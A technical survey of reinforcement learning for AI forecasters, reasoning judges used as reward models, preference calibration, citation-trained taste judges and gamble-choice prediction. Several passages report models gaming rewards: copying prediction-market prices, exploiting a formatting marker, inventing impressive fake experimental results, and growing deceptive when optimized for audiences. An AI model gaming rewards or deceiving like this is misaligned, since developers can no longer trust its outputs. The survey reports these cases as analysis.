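Live search also brings back the problem of copying, because agents can look up prices on Polymarket and other prediction markets. A rollout that finds a market price will often score well, so an agent could improve by learning where to find other people's forecasts, as Levy suspects his earlier models did. FutureWorld follows common practice in not blocking these sites and leaves their effect as an open question.

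Waiting a day for an outcome is manageable, but many important questions take months to resolve. A system that asks 500 questions a day about events 90 days away gets no results for three months, then about 500 a day. By then, however, the rollouts being scored come from an old copy of the model. After 90 daily updates, the current model might reason quite differently, and it would learn little from raising the probability of sentences it would no longer write. GRPO's limit on each update would block many of these changes anyway. Replaying the past, as Levy and Ye and colleagues do, gives immediate labels for long-range questions but requires guarding against leakage.

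### Where AI forecasters stand

The best AI systems are now about as good as the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. In a series of Metaculus contests, a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, competes against ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie.

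| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot. The bots vary widely in quality, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

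In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). On August 20, before the contest ended, a bot called laertes led the best human by 661 points to 621. De Neufville reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI agents then held five of the top ten places. He works with Preseen, which builds such agents, but a year earlier he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

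Good Judgment, the company that employs the forecasters known as Superforecasters, disputes that AI now forecasts as well as they do. In *Not So Fast*, it objects to the way ForecastBench compares the two. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions for that test in 2024. Good Judgment also says that language models haven't matched its forecasters in work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. Both Good Judgment and AI companies have a commercial interest in the answer.

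These results don't show that training on outcomes works, because many of the leading systems may not use it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes the leaders as mostly specialized systems from startups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen, which build research and forecasting software around a language model. In a post for Thinking Machines, Mantic states that it used no fine-tuning for its 2025 results in the Metaculus Cup, where it beat most of the professionals. It isn't public whether Mantic's more recent entries use a trained model, or whether the bot that won in September used outcome training.

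Other developers also appear to train models for forecasting. Torchcast, which led ForecastBench in July, combines models its developers trained with commercial ones, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, but this doesn't show what those models were trained on. Lightning Rod reports that its own small model, Foresight V4, performs about as well as much larger systems and human superforecasters, but it made this claim before the model had entered ForecastBench.

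Better research accounts for part of the specialized systems' lead. Metaculus' *FutureEval* found that winning bots drew on more sources, and that searching in several rounds tended to work better than a single search. But general-purpose models are improving quickly too, and Alexander puts them only about six months behind. By that estimate, the startups' research software and any training on outcomes give them an advantage equal to roughly half a year of ordinary progress.

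## Judges trained to predict which answer people prefer

Training a judge to predict preferences is much like training a forecaster, except that the outcome is known as soon as someone reads two replies and picks one, while a forecast may take months to resolve. A reasoning judge reads a user's request and two replies, reasons about them in text, and picks the better one. The trainer rewards it if its choice matches the preference label. Developers want such judges mainly as reward models, to score another model's replies during training.

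A conventional reward model scores each reply without writing any reasoning. In May 2025, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (*J1*) and Chen, Li and colleagues (*RM-R1*) tried to improve on this with the kind of reinforcement learning that had worked for mathematics. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) and *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describe similar judges. All four teams used GRPO but got their labels from different sources.

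| Judge | Source of the labels | Reward for the verdict | Does the reward depend on the order of the replies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | Synthetic pairs | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | In one version |
| RM-R1 | Mostly mathematics, code and other reasoning; about a tenth human ratings | +1 or −1 | No |
| Reward Reasoning Model | Checkable answers, GPT-4o's verdicts and existing preference data | +1 or −1 | No |
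| JudgeLRM | GPT-4's scores | +2 or −1.5, plus bonuses | No |

### J1: labels without voters

J1 was trained on 22,000 pairs of replies, none of which people had voted on. About 17,000 of the pairs start from real user requests. For each request, a language model wrote an altered version and answered it, and that answer became the worse reply to the original request. The other 5,000 pairs come from mathematics problems, where the worse reply has a wrong final answer.

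This method labels every pair reliably with little effort. But most people would agree that a reply to the wrong request is worse, so J1 was trained on almost no pairs that were hard to judge.

Whitehouse and colleagues also added a penalty for wrong verdicts. One benchmark score fell from 48.3 to 42.0 and another rose from 42.0 to 44.9. The penalty shouldn't matter with ordinary GRPO, because dividing by the spread of the rewards cancels its size. If J1's training included that division, these shifts are mostly chance differences between runs.

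Judges that compare two replies often favour one position, either first or second. When the team swapped the replies on pairs with checkable answers, the untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed its verdict 44% of the time. Training on both orders reduced this to 37%, and rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders reduced it to 29%. Accuracy in a single order hardly changed, but the share of pairs that J1 got right in both orders rose from 39% to 44%.

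Another version of J1 scores one reply at a time from 0 to 10, so the order of the replies can't affect the scores. The 8-billion-parameter model got 54% of the pairs right and gave tied scores on 9%. The 70-billion-parameter model got only 50.6% right on human votes, but averaging 32 scores for each reply raised this to 65.1%. Ties probably explain much of that increase.

The other teams relied less on the reward to deal with the order in which the answers appear. *Reward Reasoning Model* and *JudgeLRM* instruct the judge to ignore it. JudgeLRM gave the same verdict in both orders 84.5% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the model it started from.

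### RM-R1: criteria first, then a verdict

RM-R1 learned from about 72,000 pairs of replies, two thirds of them on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. About 7,200 pairs came from HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings. The team discarded roughly 30% of one source because every rejected reply in that part contained a formatting marker that no accepted reply had. A judge could have earned full reward on those pairs by looking for the marker, much as a forecaster can learn to copy an answer out of the question.

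RM-R1 first learned to imitate about 8,700 written judgements, then was trained on the remaining pairs with reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the judgements, but about a quarter of them reached the wrong verdict, mostly on the harder chat questions. For those, the team gave OpenAI's o3 the right verdict and had it write reasoning that led to it, which RM-R1 then learned to imitate.

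RM-R1 is prompted to decide first whether a request calls for reasoning or is ordinary chat. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself and then compares the replies with its solution. For chat, it writes a list of weighted criteria and judges the replies against them.

One request asked for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Reply A listed eleven symptoms without explanation, and reply B explained seven. A version of RM-R1 trained without the imitation stage chose A, rating it comprehensive and well organized. The full RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40% and chose B, which matched the label. Its evaluation described some of A's symptoms, including vision loss, as not typical of the disease.

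Vision loss is in fact a recognized complication of sickle-cell disease, so part of the argument for the verdict was wrong, even though the verdict itself was "right". A reward based only on the verdict would reinforce the error along with the verdict.

### Two larger sets of machine-made labels

*Reward Reasoning Model* assembled about 420,000 pairs of answers. In the largest group, 180,000 pairs, each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer to a checkable question. GPT-4o labelled another 80,000. When training the 32-billion-parameter judge, however, the team sampled Skywork-Reward, an existing preference collection, five times as often as each of the other sources.

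JudgeLRM gives each reply a score from 1 to 10. Its main reward is for favouring the same reply as GPT-4, with up to 1 extra point for matching GPT-4's scores. It earns another 0.2, which the paper calls a confidence reward, if the gap between its scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's. This bonus favours exaggerating the difference between replies over understating it. For example, if GPT-4 gave the replies 9 and 6, a judge that gives 10 and 5 earns 2.8, while one that gives 8 and 7 earns 2.6 (before the points for correct format), although both are equally far from GPT-4's scores.

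### How much of the gain is in mathematics and code

Measuring what reasoning adds requires a second judge trained on the same data without reasoning. *J1* has no such control. *Reward Reasoning Model* has the cleanest one, DirectJudge, which started from the same base models and learned from the same pairs but gives its verdict immediately. The table shows gains in percentage points.

| Judge | Compared with | Human votes or chat | Checkable or reasoning tasks |
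|---|---|---|---|
| J1, 8 billion parameters | Untrained model | +3.9 (human votes) | +4.5 |
| J1, 70 billion | Untrained model | +0.4 (human votes) | +7.2 |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 7 billion | DirectJudge | +1.7 (chat), +0.7 (hard chat) | +10.5 |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32 billion | DirectJudge | −1.4 (chat), −4.0 (hard chat) | +7.4 |
| RM-R1, 32 billion | Untrained model | −0.5 (chat), +8.8 (hard chat) | +8.9 |

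At 32 billion parameters, Reward Reasoning Model's overall score on the benchmark RewardBench was only 0.8 points above DirectJudge's. The overall score is the average of four categories. The reasoning category raised it by 1.85 points relative to DirectJudge, and the other three together lowered it by about 1. The drop in the hard chat category was about 18 of 456 pairs, so chance may explain much of it. Both sizes of Reward Reasoning Model also did slightly better than DirectJudge on PandaLM, a test of about 1,000 pairs labelled by people, by 2.6 and 2.1 points.

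Training raised the larger J1 model's accuracy from 65.7% to 72.9% on checkable tasks and from 65.9% to 66.3% on 10,200 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. If J1 and the untrained model disagreed on a fifth of those votes, the 0.4-point gain would have a standard error of about 0.44 points, so the true gain could easily be zero.

The lack of progress on votes doesn't prove that reasoning is useless for predicting them. If users split 70 to 30 on a typical pair of answers, even a judge that always picks the majority's choice will match only 70% of individual votes. A conventional 27-billion-parameter reward model scored 68.3% on the same test, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.0%. These judges may all be close to the limit. Accuracy alone can't show whether they are, because an error on a closely split pair lowers the score as much as any other error.

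RM-R1 offers the best evidence of a gain outside mathematics and code. When Chen, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model to give only the verdict, it averaged 77.4 on three benchmarks, compared with 81.2 for RM-R1. The gap was largest on RMB, which tests helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 everyday situations. The verdict-only model scored 65.9 there, and RM-R1 scored 73.0.

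But most of that gap came from imitation. Using the roughly 9,000 examples from the first stage, a model trained on verdicts alone scored 66.9 on RMB, and one trained on the written judgements scored 72.0. Reinforcement learning on the rest of the data added only one more point. RM-R1 improved on everyday requests mainly by copying the reasoning of Claude and o3.

JudgeLRM also beat a copy of its base model fine-tuned on the same data, agreeing with PandaLM's human labels 78.3% of the time against the copy's 73.6%. Its lead tended to be larger in subjects where more of the pairs required reasoning, though this trend, while clear, rests on only five categories. On office software, where only 7% of pairs required reasoning, the two models were level on F1, the paper's main accuracy measure. On entertainment and media, where 29% did, JudgeLRM led by 4.5 points.

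### Using a judge to train another model

A judge's accuracy on a benchmark matters less than how well a model performs after training on its verdicts. *Reward Reasoning Model* was an early test of this, and used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on labels from different judges. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the model scored 18.3 before training, 51.9 with GPT-4o's labels and 55.4 with labels from the paper's own 32-billion-parameter judge. The margins of error are nearly three points each way, so that judge's lead over GPT-4o is uncertain.

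*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, March 2026) turned the idea into a general method called RLLM, short for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model. A language model first learns to judge, with rewards from questions whose answers a program can check. It then compares several replies from a second model at once, and its verdicts serve as the second model's rewards. The judge trains on replies from the model it will later grade, so it learns to recognize that model's typical mistakes.

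Aggarwal and colleagues report that RLLM did better than both conventional reward models and rule-based checkers in mathematics and physics, and on instruction-following tasks with no checkable answer. A judge trained on the second model's own replies also worked better than one trained on other replies, and better than GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model given only a prompt.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that a judge can get a decent test score and still fail badly when used to train a model. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems whose answers are long mathematical expressions, using three graders to compare each answer with the known one. They also tested all three graders on 168 hard comparisons labeled by humans.

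| Grader | Agreement with human labels | Trained model's average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 13.3 |
| Math-verify, a rule-based program | 6% | 16.3 |
| General-verifier, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters | 83% | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95% | 31.8 |

The 6% figure understates the rule-based program's accuracy, because the team chose only comparisons on which the program disagreed with o3. Still, the grader that was right five times in six on this test did more harm in training than the rule-based program, and left the model worse than before training. That grader had the correct answer for each comparison. A judge that predicts people's preferences has no such reference, so similar errors would be harder to notice.

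*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), also from March, tested using judges to train models on tasks without checkable answers. It reports that reasoning judges and ordinary ones had substantially different effects. Another, "gold-standard" judge evaluated the results, so the test can't reveal faults that this judge shares with the judges being tested.

### When 60% of raters prefer A

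Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A to reply B. A judge that names A in a fraction $q$ of its rollouts, and earns 1 for matching the majority, has an expected reward of $q$. It does best by always naming A. Replacing the majority label with the vote of one random rater doesn't help, because the expected reward is then

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

which still rises all the way to $q=1$. This is the same straight line that makes a forecaster overconfident when the trainer pays only for picking the right side.

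A judge could instead output the probability that a rater will prefer answer A, and the trainer could score that probability with the Brier rule. But this works only if the labels are individual votes.

| Stated chance that a rater prefers A | Brier loss with the majority label | Average Brier loss with individual votes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

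With majority labels, the pair always resolves in favour of A, so a proper scoring rule correctly rewards a forecast of 100%. But the judge is then forecasting what most people will prefer rather than what an individual person will prefer.

In practice, the majority label comes from a handful of raters, and the number of raters affects how often each answer wins. If 60% of people prefer answer A, it wins 65% of the time when three random raters vote. It wins 68% of the time with five raters, about 85% with 25, and about 98% with 101. A well-calibrated judge would therefore become more confident whenever the developer hired more raters, even if people's preferences stayed the same.

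A developer who has several votes $v_1,\dots,v_n$ on a pair can use all of them by scoring the judge against the share $s$ that went to A. The average Brier loss over the votes is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q-v_i)^2 = (q-s)^2 + s(1-s)$$

and the judge can't affect the last term. Scoring against the share therefore gives the same incentive as scoring against every vote in turn. It is also less noisy than scoring against one vote. At a true split of 60 to 40, a single vote has a standard deviation of 49 percentage points and the share from five votes has one of 22.

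Calibration matters little if the judge only has to pick the better of two replies, since A is the right choice whether 60% or 99% of people prefer it. It matters more when the judge trains another model. For example, 95% of raters might prefer a reply with a factual error corrected, and 60% might prefer one with a cheerful opening added. A judge trained to match the majority would give both changes the maximum score, while a calibrated judge would score the correction 45 points above an even split and the opening only 10 points above. If the model had to choose between the two changes, only the calibrated judge would train it to favor the correction. Either judge would still train it to add the cheerful opening when nothing else has to be given up for it, even though 40% of raters prefer replies without it.

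### Whether reasoning models notice disagreement

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether language models can predict how raters will split. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it with ordinary chat models, which they ran with and without written reasoning. The models had 8 to 671 billion parameters. The 60 setups also differed in whether the prompt included examples and whether the model stated the split directly or gave ten separate verdicts.

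The five datasets covered hate speech, three kinds of emotion in online posts, and HelpSteer2's preferences between chatbot replies. For each dataset, the team drew about 1,000 random items and another 200 on which at least a third of the raters were in the minority.

On the divided items, the R1 models came closer to the real split than the chat models in only 18% of the comparisons. Making the R1 models reason for longer rarely helped. Chat models did better when they reasoned first in 70% of the comparisons, so reasoning itself wasn't the problem. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on questions with one right answer may harm a model's ability to recognize several defensible ones. In the 40 cases they read where DeepSeek-R1 and a chat model disagreed, R1's output usually relied on the assumption that every rater would apply the written guidelines the same way. The chat model's output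 was more likely to take raters' different backgrounds into account.

However, the divided items mainly test for overconfidence. The minority's share on these items is always between a third and a half, so a model that answered 50% every time would never be off by more than 17 points. On HelpSteer2's divided pairs, the R1 models were off by 24 points on average without examples in the prompt, and chat models that reasoned were off by 20. Both did worse than they would have by always answering 50%.

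On the random items, where raters mostly agree, the R1 models came closer to the real split in 62% of the comparisons. One would expect that pattern if they simply give more extreme answers. They were no better than the chat models at predicting which items would divide people, and every model did this poorly on HelpSteer2, with an average correlation between predicted and actual disagreement of 0.10 to 0.18.

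The study is also limited as evidence about reinforcement learning. Only the largest R1 model learned by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, while the four smaller ones learned by imitating its written reasoning. None of them had trained as a judge of preferences, so the results don't show how J1 or RM-R1 would do on the same items.

### Asking a judge for a probability

J1 can already give a rough probability. Whitehouse and colleagues sampled 32 verdicts for each pair and took the most common one, and the share of verdicts for A could serve as a forecast. However, the reward pushes that share towards 0% or 100%, and Ni and colleagues found that asking for a number works better than sampling verdicts. In 98% of the comparisons on the divided items, stated shares were closer to the real split than shares calculated from ten sampled verdicts. Sampling was better at the separate task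 of finding the majority's choice.

Ni and colleagues also trained two small language models directly on vote shares, with squared error as the loss. On HelpSteer2's divided pairs, the better of the two was off by 9 points on average, compared with 18 for the best of the large models. Always answering 50% would do almost as well, since it is off by 10 points when five raters split three to two. On random HelpSteer2 pairs, the same small model's predicted disagreement had a correlation of 0.003 with actual disagreement. The model had learned that people often disagree about chatbot replies, but not which replies they disagree about. It did much better on hate speech, with a correlation of 0.43, so the method can work where the text gives clearer signs of controversy.

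A reasoning judge could learn the same task from the reward that Damani and colleagues designed for factual answers. The judge picks a reply and gives a confidence $q$. It scores one point if a rater agrees, minus the Brier score of $q$. In the 60% example, picking A with 60% confidence scores 0.36 on average, and picking A with full confidence scores 0.20. Picking B scores at most 0.16. The best policy is therefore to pick the reply that most raters prefer and set $q$ to the share who prefer it. As with forecasts, the trainer would have to leave out GRPO's standard-deviation normalization.

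Such a judge would need many individual votes. By the formula for comparing two forecasts, it takes about 24 votes to show that 60% is a better answer than 100%, and 384 to show that it is better than 70%. Few pairs of replies will get that many, so the judge would have to learn from similar disagreements across thousands of pairs. Datasets that keep only the majority's verdict no longer contain the individual votes this requires.

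## Citations and risky choices: preferences read from behaviour

Ordinary behaviour can provide far more preference data than paid raters, who give only a few votes on each pair of replies. This is because people reveal preferences without rating anything, as when a researcher cites one paper and ignores another. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a judge trained on citations. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), Zhu, Xie and colleagues trained a model on people's choices between gambles.

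### Which paper has more citations

The citation team started with 2.1 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv by the end of 2024. It paired papers in the same narrow subject category from about the same date. It kept a pair if one paper had at least 8 more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

The judge reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, reasons about them, and predicts which has more citations. The reward is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and GRPO compares eight rollouts per pair. Like most judges trained on raters' labels, this one isn't rewarded for reporting how close a pair is.

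In testing, the judge got a pair right only if it picked the right paper whichever one came first. The main test used 1,000 pairs with wider gaps, where the citation counts differed by at least 32 and by at least half the higher count. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of two models got right.

| Test | 4 billion parameters: before | After | 30 billion parameters: before | After |
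|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 58.1 | 77.3 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Papers from 2025 | 64.7 | 80.9 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Papers from September to December 2025 | 68.6 | 80.4 | 69.6 | 81.4 |
| Physics, after training on computer science only | 51.8 | 60.6 | 64.4 | 70.9 |
| Biology preprints | 53.1 | 56.3 | 65.0 | 70.6 |
| Peer-review scores | 65.3 | 79.4 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Online attention scores | 70.5 | 82.6 | 78.1 | 86.3 |

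The larger judge also beat GPT-5.4 Thinking on the main test. The biology gains are weak evidence because they amount to only five and nine pairs out of 160.

Some of the improvement may come from learning to ignore the order of the papers rather than from better scientific judgement. Under the two-order rule, a judge that flips a coin each time scores 25%, and one that always picks the first paper scores zero. One untrained model with 1.5 billion parameters scored about 5%, so it must usually have favoured a position or failed to give a usable answer. Learning to ignore order would raise scores in every field and on every measure, including those absent from training. Single-order accuracy would help separate this effect from better judgement.

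### Forecasting a count the model may know

A citation count is a collective preference, but it is also an outcome someone could have forecast when the paper came out. The judge has to pick which paper has more citations as of December 10, 2025, the date given in the prompt, even if both are ten years old. This differs slightly from forecasting because the model's training data may include what happened to the papers after publication.

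Some of the judge's reasoning relies on such hindsight. When comparing two papers from 2015, it favoured one on quantum algorithms partly because quantum computing had grown so much since. In another case, it said that a paper on the software library Open3D had over 10,000 citations. Training rewards the model for recalling that figure, whether or not it is right.

Memory alone probably predicts citations poorly. Shen (2026), in *LLM-Metrics*, found a correlation of only 0.15 between citation counts and how strongly 17 language models remembered papers. The test on papers from September to December 2025 is better evidence against simple recall, because these papers appeared after the release of both models in the table, and training still improved each model by about 12 percentage points. With 194 pairs, the margin of error on each score is about six points either way.

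Separating training and test papers by publication date doesn't fully separate their outcomes. A paper from December 2024 is labelled using citations made in 2025, which reflect what researchers cared about while the test papers were being written. A stricter design would have the model predict each paper's citation count at a fixed age, such as three years, and train only on papers that reached that age before the first test paper appeared. The model would still have learned from pretraining how older fields developed. Training only on papers newer than the model would solve that, but the dataset would be much smaller and the citations would take a long time to accumulate.

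In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a "teacher" model to revise written scoring rules for a "student" model. The teacher uses later evidence, such as follow-up work and citations, but the student sees only the original proposal. A screening step rejects rules that contain outcomes or depend on later information. The student's weights don't change, so people can inspect everything it learns from the teacher. The student may still draw on information about later events from its original training, which Fan and colleagues acknowledge they can't control.

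### Rewarding ideas for looking citable

The citation team then used its 4-billion-parameter judge to train an idea generator, Scientific Thinker. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. The judge compares the proposals, and GRPO reinforces the ones the judge ranks higher. Training used 4,000 seed papers.

GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on whether the trained or the untrained generator's proposal would get more citations. Nobody carried out the proposed research. The trained 30-billion-parameter generator won 81.5% of the time. A generator trained with rewards from the judge's untrained base model won 73.0%. Since an even contest would be 50%, nearly three quarters of the improvement didn't require any training on citations. For seed papers from later in 2025, the win rates were 83.0% and 70.5%, and the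 share was about three fifths.

The three graders agreed with actual citation counts on 84.4% of real pairs, which is good but doesn't settle how well they judge proposals. Unlike real abstracts, the generator's abstracts report results of experiments that never took place. One proposal claimed that its financial system, MarketFlow, made fewer reasoning errors than existing models. The untrained generator invented results too, but training encourages more impressive ones. Removing all results from the proposals before judging them would take away that incentive. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* suggests carrying out some of the ideas, which would be a much better test.

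Rewarding a model for winning over an audience can have worse effects than exaggeration. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that when models were optimized for sales, votes and social media engagement with simulated audiences, small gains in performance came with sharp increases in deception and disinformation.

### Popularity, exposure and fashion

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations reflect the prestige of the venue and the authors' networks. The judge's reasoning gives this objection some support. When it correctly picked Google's report on Gemini 2.5 over a paper on extracting information from text, it gave the "brand power" of the Gemini name as a reason.

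Cited papers also gain exposure, because people find papers through other papers' references. Suppose two equally good papers receive 40 citations between them. If each citation is equally likely to go to either paper, the final counts differ enough to pass the training filter 27% of the time. If instead each paper starts with one of the 40 citations, and each later citation goes to a paper with probability equal to that paper's current share of the total, every split from 1–39 to 39–1 is equally likely. Of these 39 splits, 32 pass the filter, or 82%.

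Luck of this kind adds noise to the labels, but a judge can't predict it from an abstract. Famous products and fashionable topics are a bigger problem because they appear in the text, so the judge can learn to reward them.

The citation team also measured accuracy on two controlled sets of paper pairs. The first had 541 pairs, with both papers in each pair linked to the same computer science professor, subject and three-month period. The second had 245 pairs with closely similar titles and abstracts. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these sets, so differences in broad topic or one author's fame can't explain the whole gain. The papers in a pair could still differ in their other authors, or in whether they came with a well-known product, and the team accepts that its controls can't remove every bias in citations.

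The good result on online attention scores doesn't resolve the objection, since attention is close to what the critics say citations measure. Peer-review scores are more useful because reviewers give them before most citations arrive. But the team used only the highest- and lowest-rated tenths of submissions to a machine-learning conference, with a typical gap of about six points on a ten-point scale. The judge can distinguish an outstanding submission from a very weak one, which is much easier than choosing between two good ones.

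Gong and colleagues prefer to train models on where a paper was published, since editors decide before any citations exist. Their models read a short research pitch, without author or journal names, and place it in one of four tiers of journal prestige. In management research, models fine-tuned directly on the tiers got 55% to 59% right, compared with 41.6% for the majority vote of a panel of editors and editorial board members. A model trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing got only 40.3%. This was one setup in one field, but it suggests that reasoning may not help much when the label reflects tastes that people can't easily put into words.

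What journals in each tier favour changes over time. A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent articles, while one trained on more papers, and newer ones, scored 58.3%. The first model also placed about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, which the team attributes to rising standards.

Even a perfect measure of collective taste wouldn't be enough for a researcher to decide what to work on, because individual tastes differ. Fan and colleagues asked seven quantum-algorithm researchers to make 15 comparisons each, and found that some had opposite preferences between the same two proposals. One researcher may value novelty while another wants broad usefulness, so a single citation ranking can't match both their preferences.

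### Predicting choices between gambles

Fame and exposure matter much less when people choose between two gambles described in full. Zhu and colleagues used choices13k, a dataset that gives the share of participants who picked each option in 14,564 problems. One problem offers a certain $27 or a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason about each problem and then state what share of people would choose each option. With $q$ for the predicted share choosing option B and $s$ for the actual share, the main reward was

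$$1-|q-s|$$

with up to 0.5 extra for the right format. This unsquared reward drives forecasts of single outcomes to 0% or 100%, but here the label is itself a share, so the reward is highest when $q$ equals $s$.

Reinforcement learning reduced the mean squared error on 1,462 held-out problems from 0.0694 to 0.0148, or from a typical error of about 26 percentage points to 12. Supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to write the two numbers without reasoning, reached 0.0144, a difference well within chance. Reinforcement learning took 80 hours on four graphics processors, while fine-tuning took about five hours on one, so reinforcement learning is worth the extra computation only if the model's explanations are valuable.

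The first attempts, with ordinary GRPO, failed. The model calculated each option's expected value (its average payoff) and then predicted 50% every time, the most common share in the data. Other rewards didn't help, but removing the standard-deviation normalization did. Zhu and colleagues think dividing by the standard deviation gave too much weight to problems on which the rollouts scored about the same. Levy's early forecasting models also ended up predicting 50% on every question, and this result makes it more plausible that normalization was the cause there too.

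### Whether the explanations describe people

GPT-4.1 labelled the psychological ideas in the trained model's reasoning. Expected value and risk aversion were by far the most common, followed by loss aversion (a stronger reaction to losses than to equal gains) and then the certainty effect (an extra preference for certain outcomes).

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the reasoning affected the predictions by removing each model's final answer and giving its reasoning to the other model to finish.

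| Model giving the final answer | Error with its own reasoning | Error with the other model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.0694 | 0.0212 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 0.0148 | 0.0695 |

The predictions clearly depend on the text. Reasoning written by the fine-tuned models did not help the untrained model in this way. However, the trained model's reasoning often includes a step that combines the factors into a prediction. The untrained model could have copied a figure or a strong hint from that step, so the swap should be repeated with such steps removed.

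Reasoning that produces a good prediction may not describe how people actually decide. Three experiments with artificial data help to check this, because the researchers knew exactly how the "choices" had been generated. When the data showed everyone choosing the option with the higher expected value, the model's reasoning correctly came to focus on expected value, but still sometimes mentioned risk aversion. When the choice shares were random, the model predicted 50% throughout and its reasoning turned to gibberish, much as noisy rewards had corrupted the football forecaster's reasoning.

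In the third experiment, the shares of people choosing each option depended only on how many possible results each option had. If option A had one and option B had two, two thirds of people supposedly chose A. The model learned to predict these shares to within about 3 percentage points on average. Yet complexity aversion rose only from about 16th to 6th among the ideas in its reasoning, and most of its explanations still discussed considerations that had no effect on the shares. The prompt may have encouraged this by presenting the task as predicting human choices.

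So frequent mentions of risk aversion in the model's reasoning are weak evidence that risk aversion drives people's choices. Much of the model's accuracy may come from arithmetic. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024), by two of the same researchers and a colleague, had already shown that practice at arithmetic helps a model predict such decisions. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, 20 volunteers found the trained model's reasoning more reasonable than the untrained model's 61.5% of the time, but this measures only how convincing the reasoning is.

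A better test would change the gambles so that different explanations predict different choices. Suppose people choose a certain $10 over an even chance of winning $40 or losing $15, and the model attributes this to loss aversion. Adding $20 to every payoff makes it a choice between a certain $30 and an even chance of $60 or $5. The spread is the same but nobody can lose money, so many more people should gamble if loss aversion was the reason, while little should change if they dislike the spread. Researchers could record the model's explanation before running the new problem with real participants.

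Even then, a share can't show whether people decide in different ways or each person chooses inconsistently. Telling these apart would require each participant's choices over many problems, which the shares don't include.

What the model already knows also limits the method. Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model that rarely compared expected values in its reasoning, had an error of 0.0526 after reinforcement learning and 0.0162 after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues doubt that a model trained before Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory, their account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, would have discovered it through reinforcement learning.

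## A theorem on what preference comparisons cannot teach

The gambling data recorded what share of people chose each option, but most preference labels for chatbot replies record only which of two replies a person preferred. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove that even an unlimited number of such labels can contain too little information to train a model well. They see this as one reason training on human preferences hasn't produced the careful reasoning that came from training on mathematics and code.

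### Questions as voters

Zhao and colleagues treat a pretrained model as a fixed set of strategies, such as answering directly or rechecking every step. In their account, post-training adds no new strategies and only changes which one the model uses for each question. They base this partly on findings that models can learn to reason from worked examples full of errors, or from reinforcement learning on a single problem. Neither method should work if training had to teach reasoning from scratch.

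The model can't match strategies to questions perfectly because it sorts questions into a limited number of internal types and has to treat all questions of one type alike. For example, it may not distinguish in advance between mathematics problems that need careful checking and those that don't.

This makes training resemble an election, with questions as the voters and strategies as the candidates. Each type of question is an electoral district, and the strategy that wins there is used for every question of that type. Earlier work used the same analogy for raters who disagree with each other, but here the problem arises even if one person with perfectly consistent tastes supplies every label.

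### The strategy that always comes second

Suppose a model can't tell three questions apart and has to use one strategy for all of them. The table, adapted from an example by Zhao and colleagues, gives the quality of each strategy's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives each strategy's score under the Borda count, a voting rule that awards a candidate one point for each rival it beats on each ballot.

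| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total quality | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

C has the highest total, but it comes second on every question, so the Borda count picks A.

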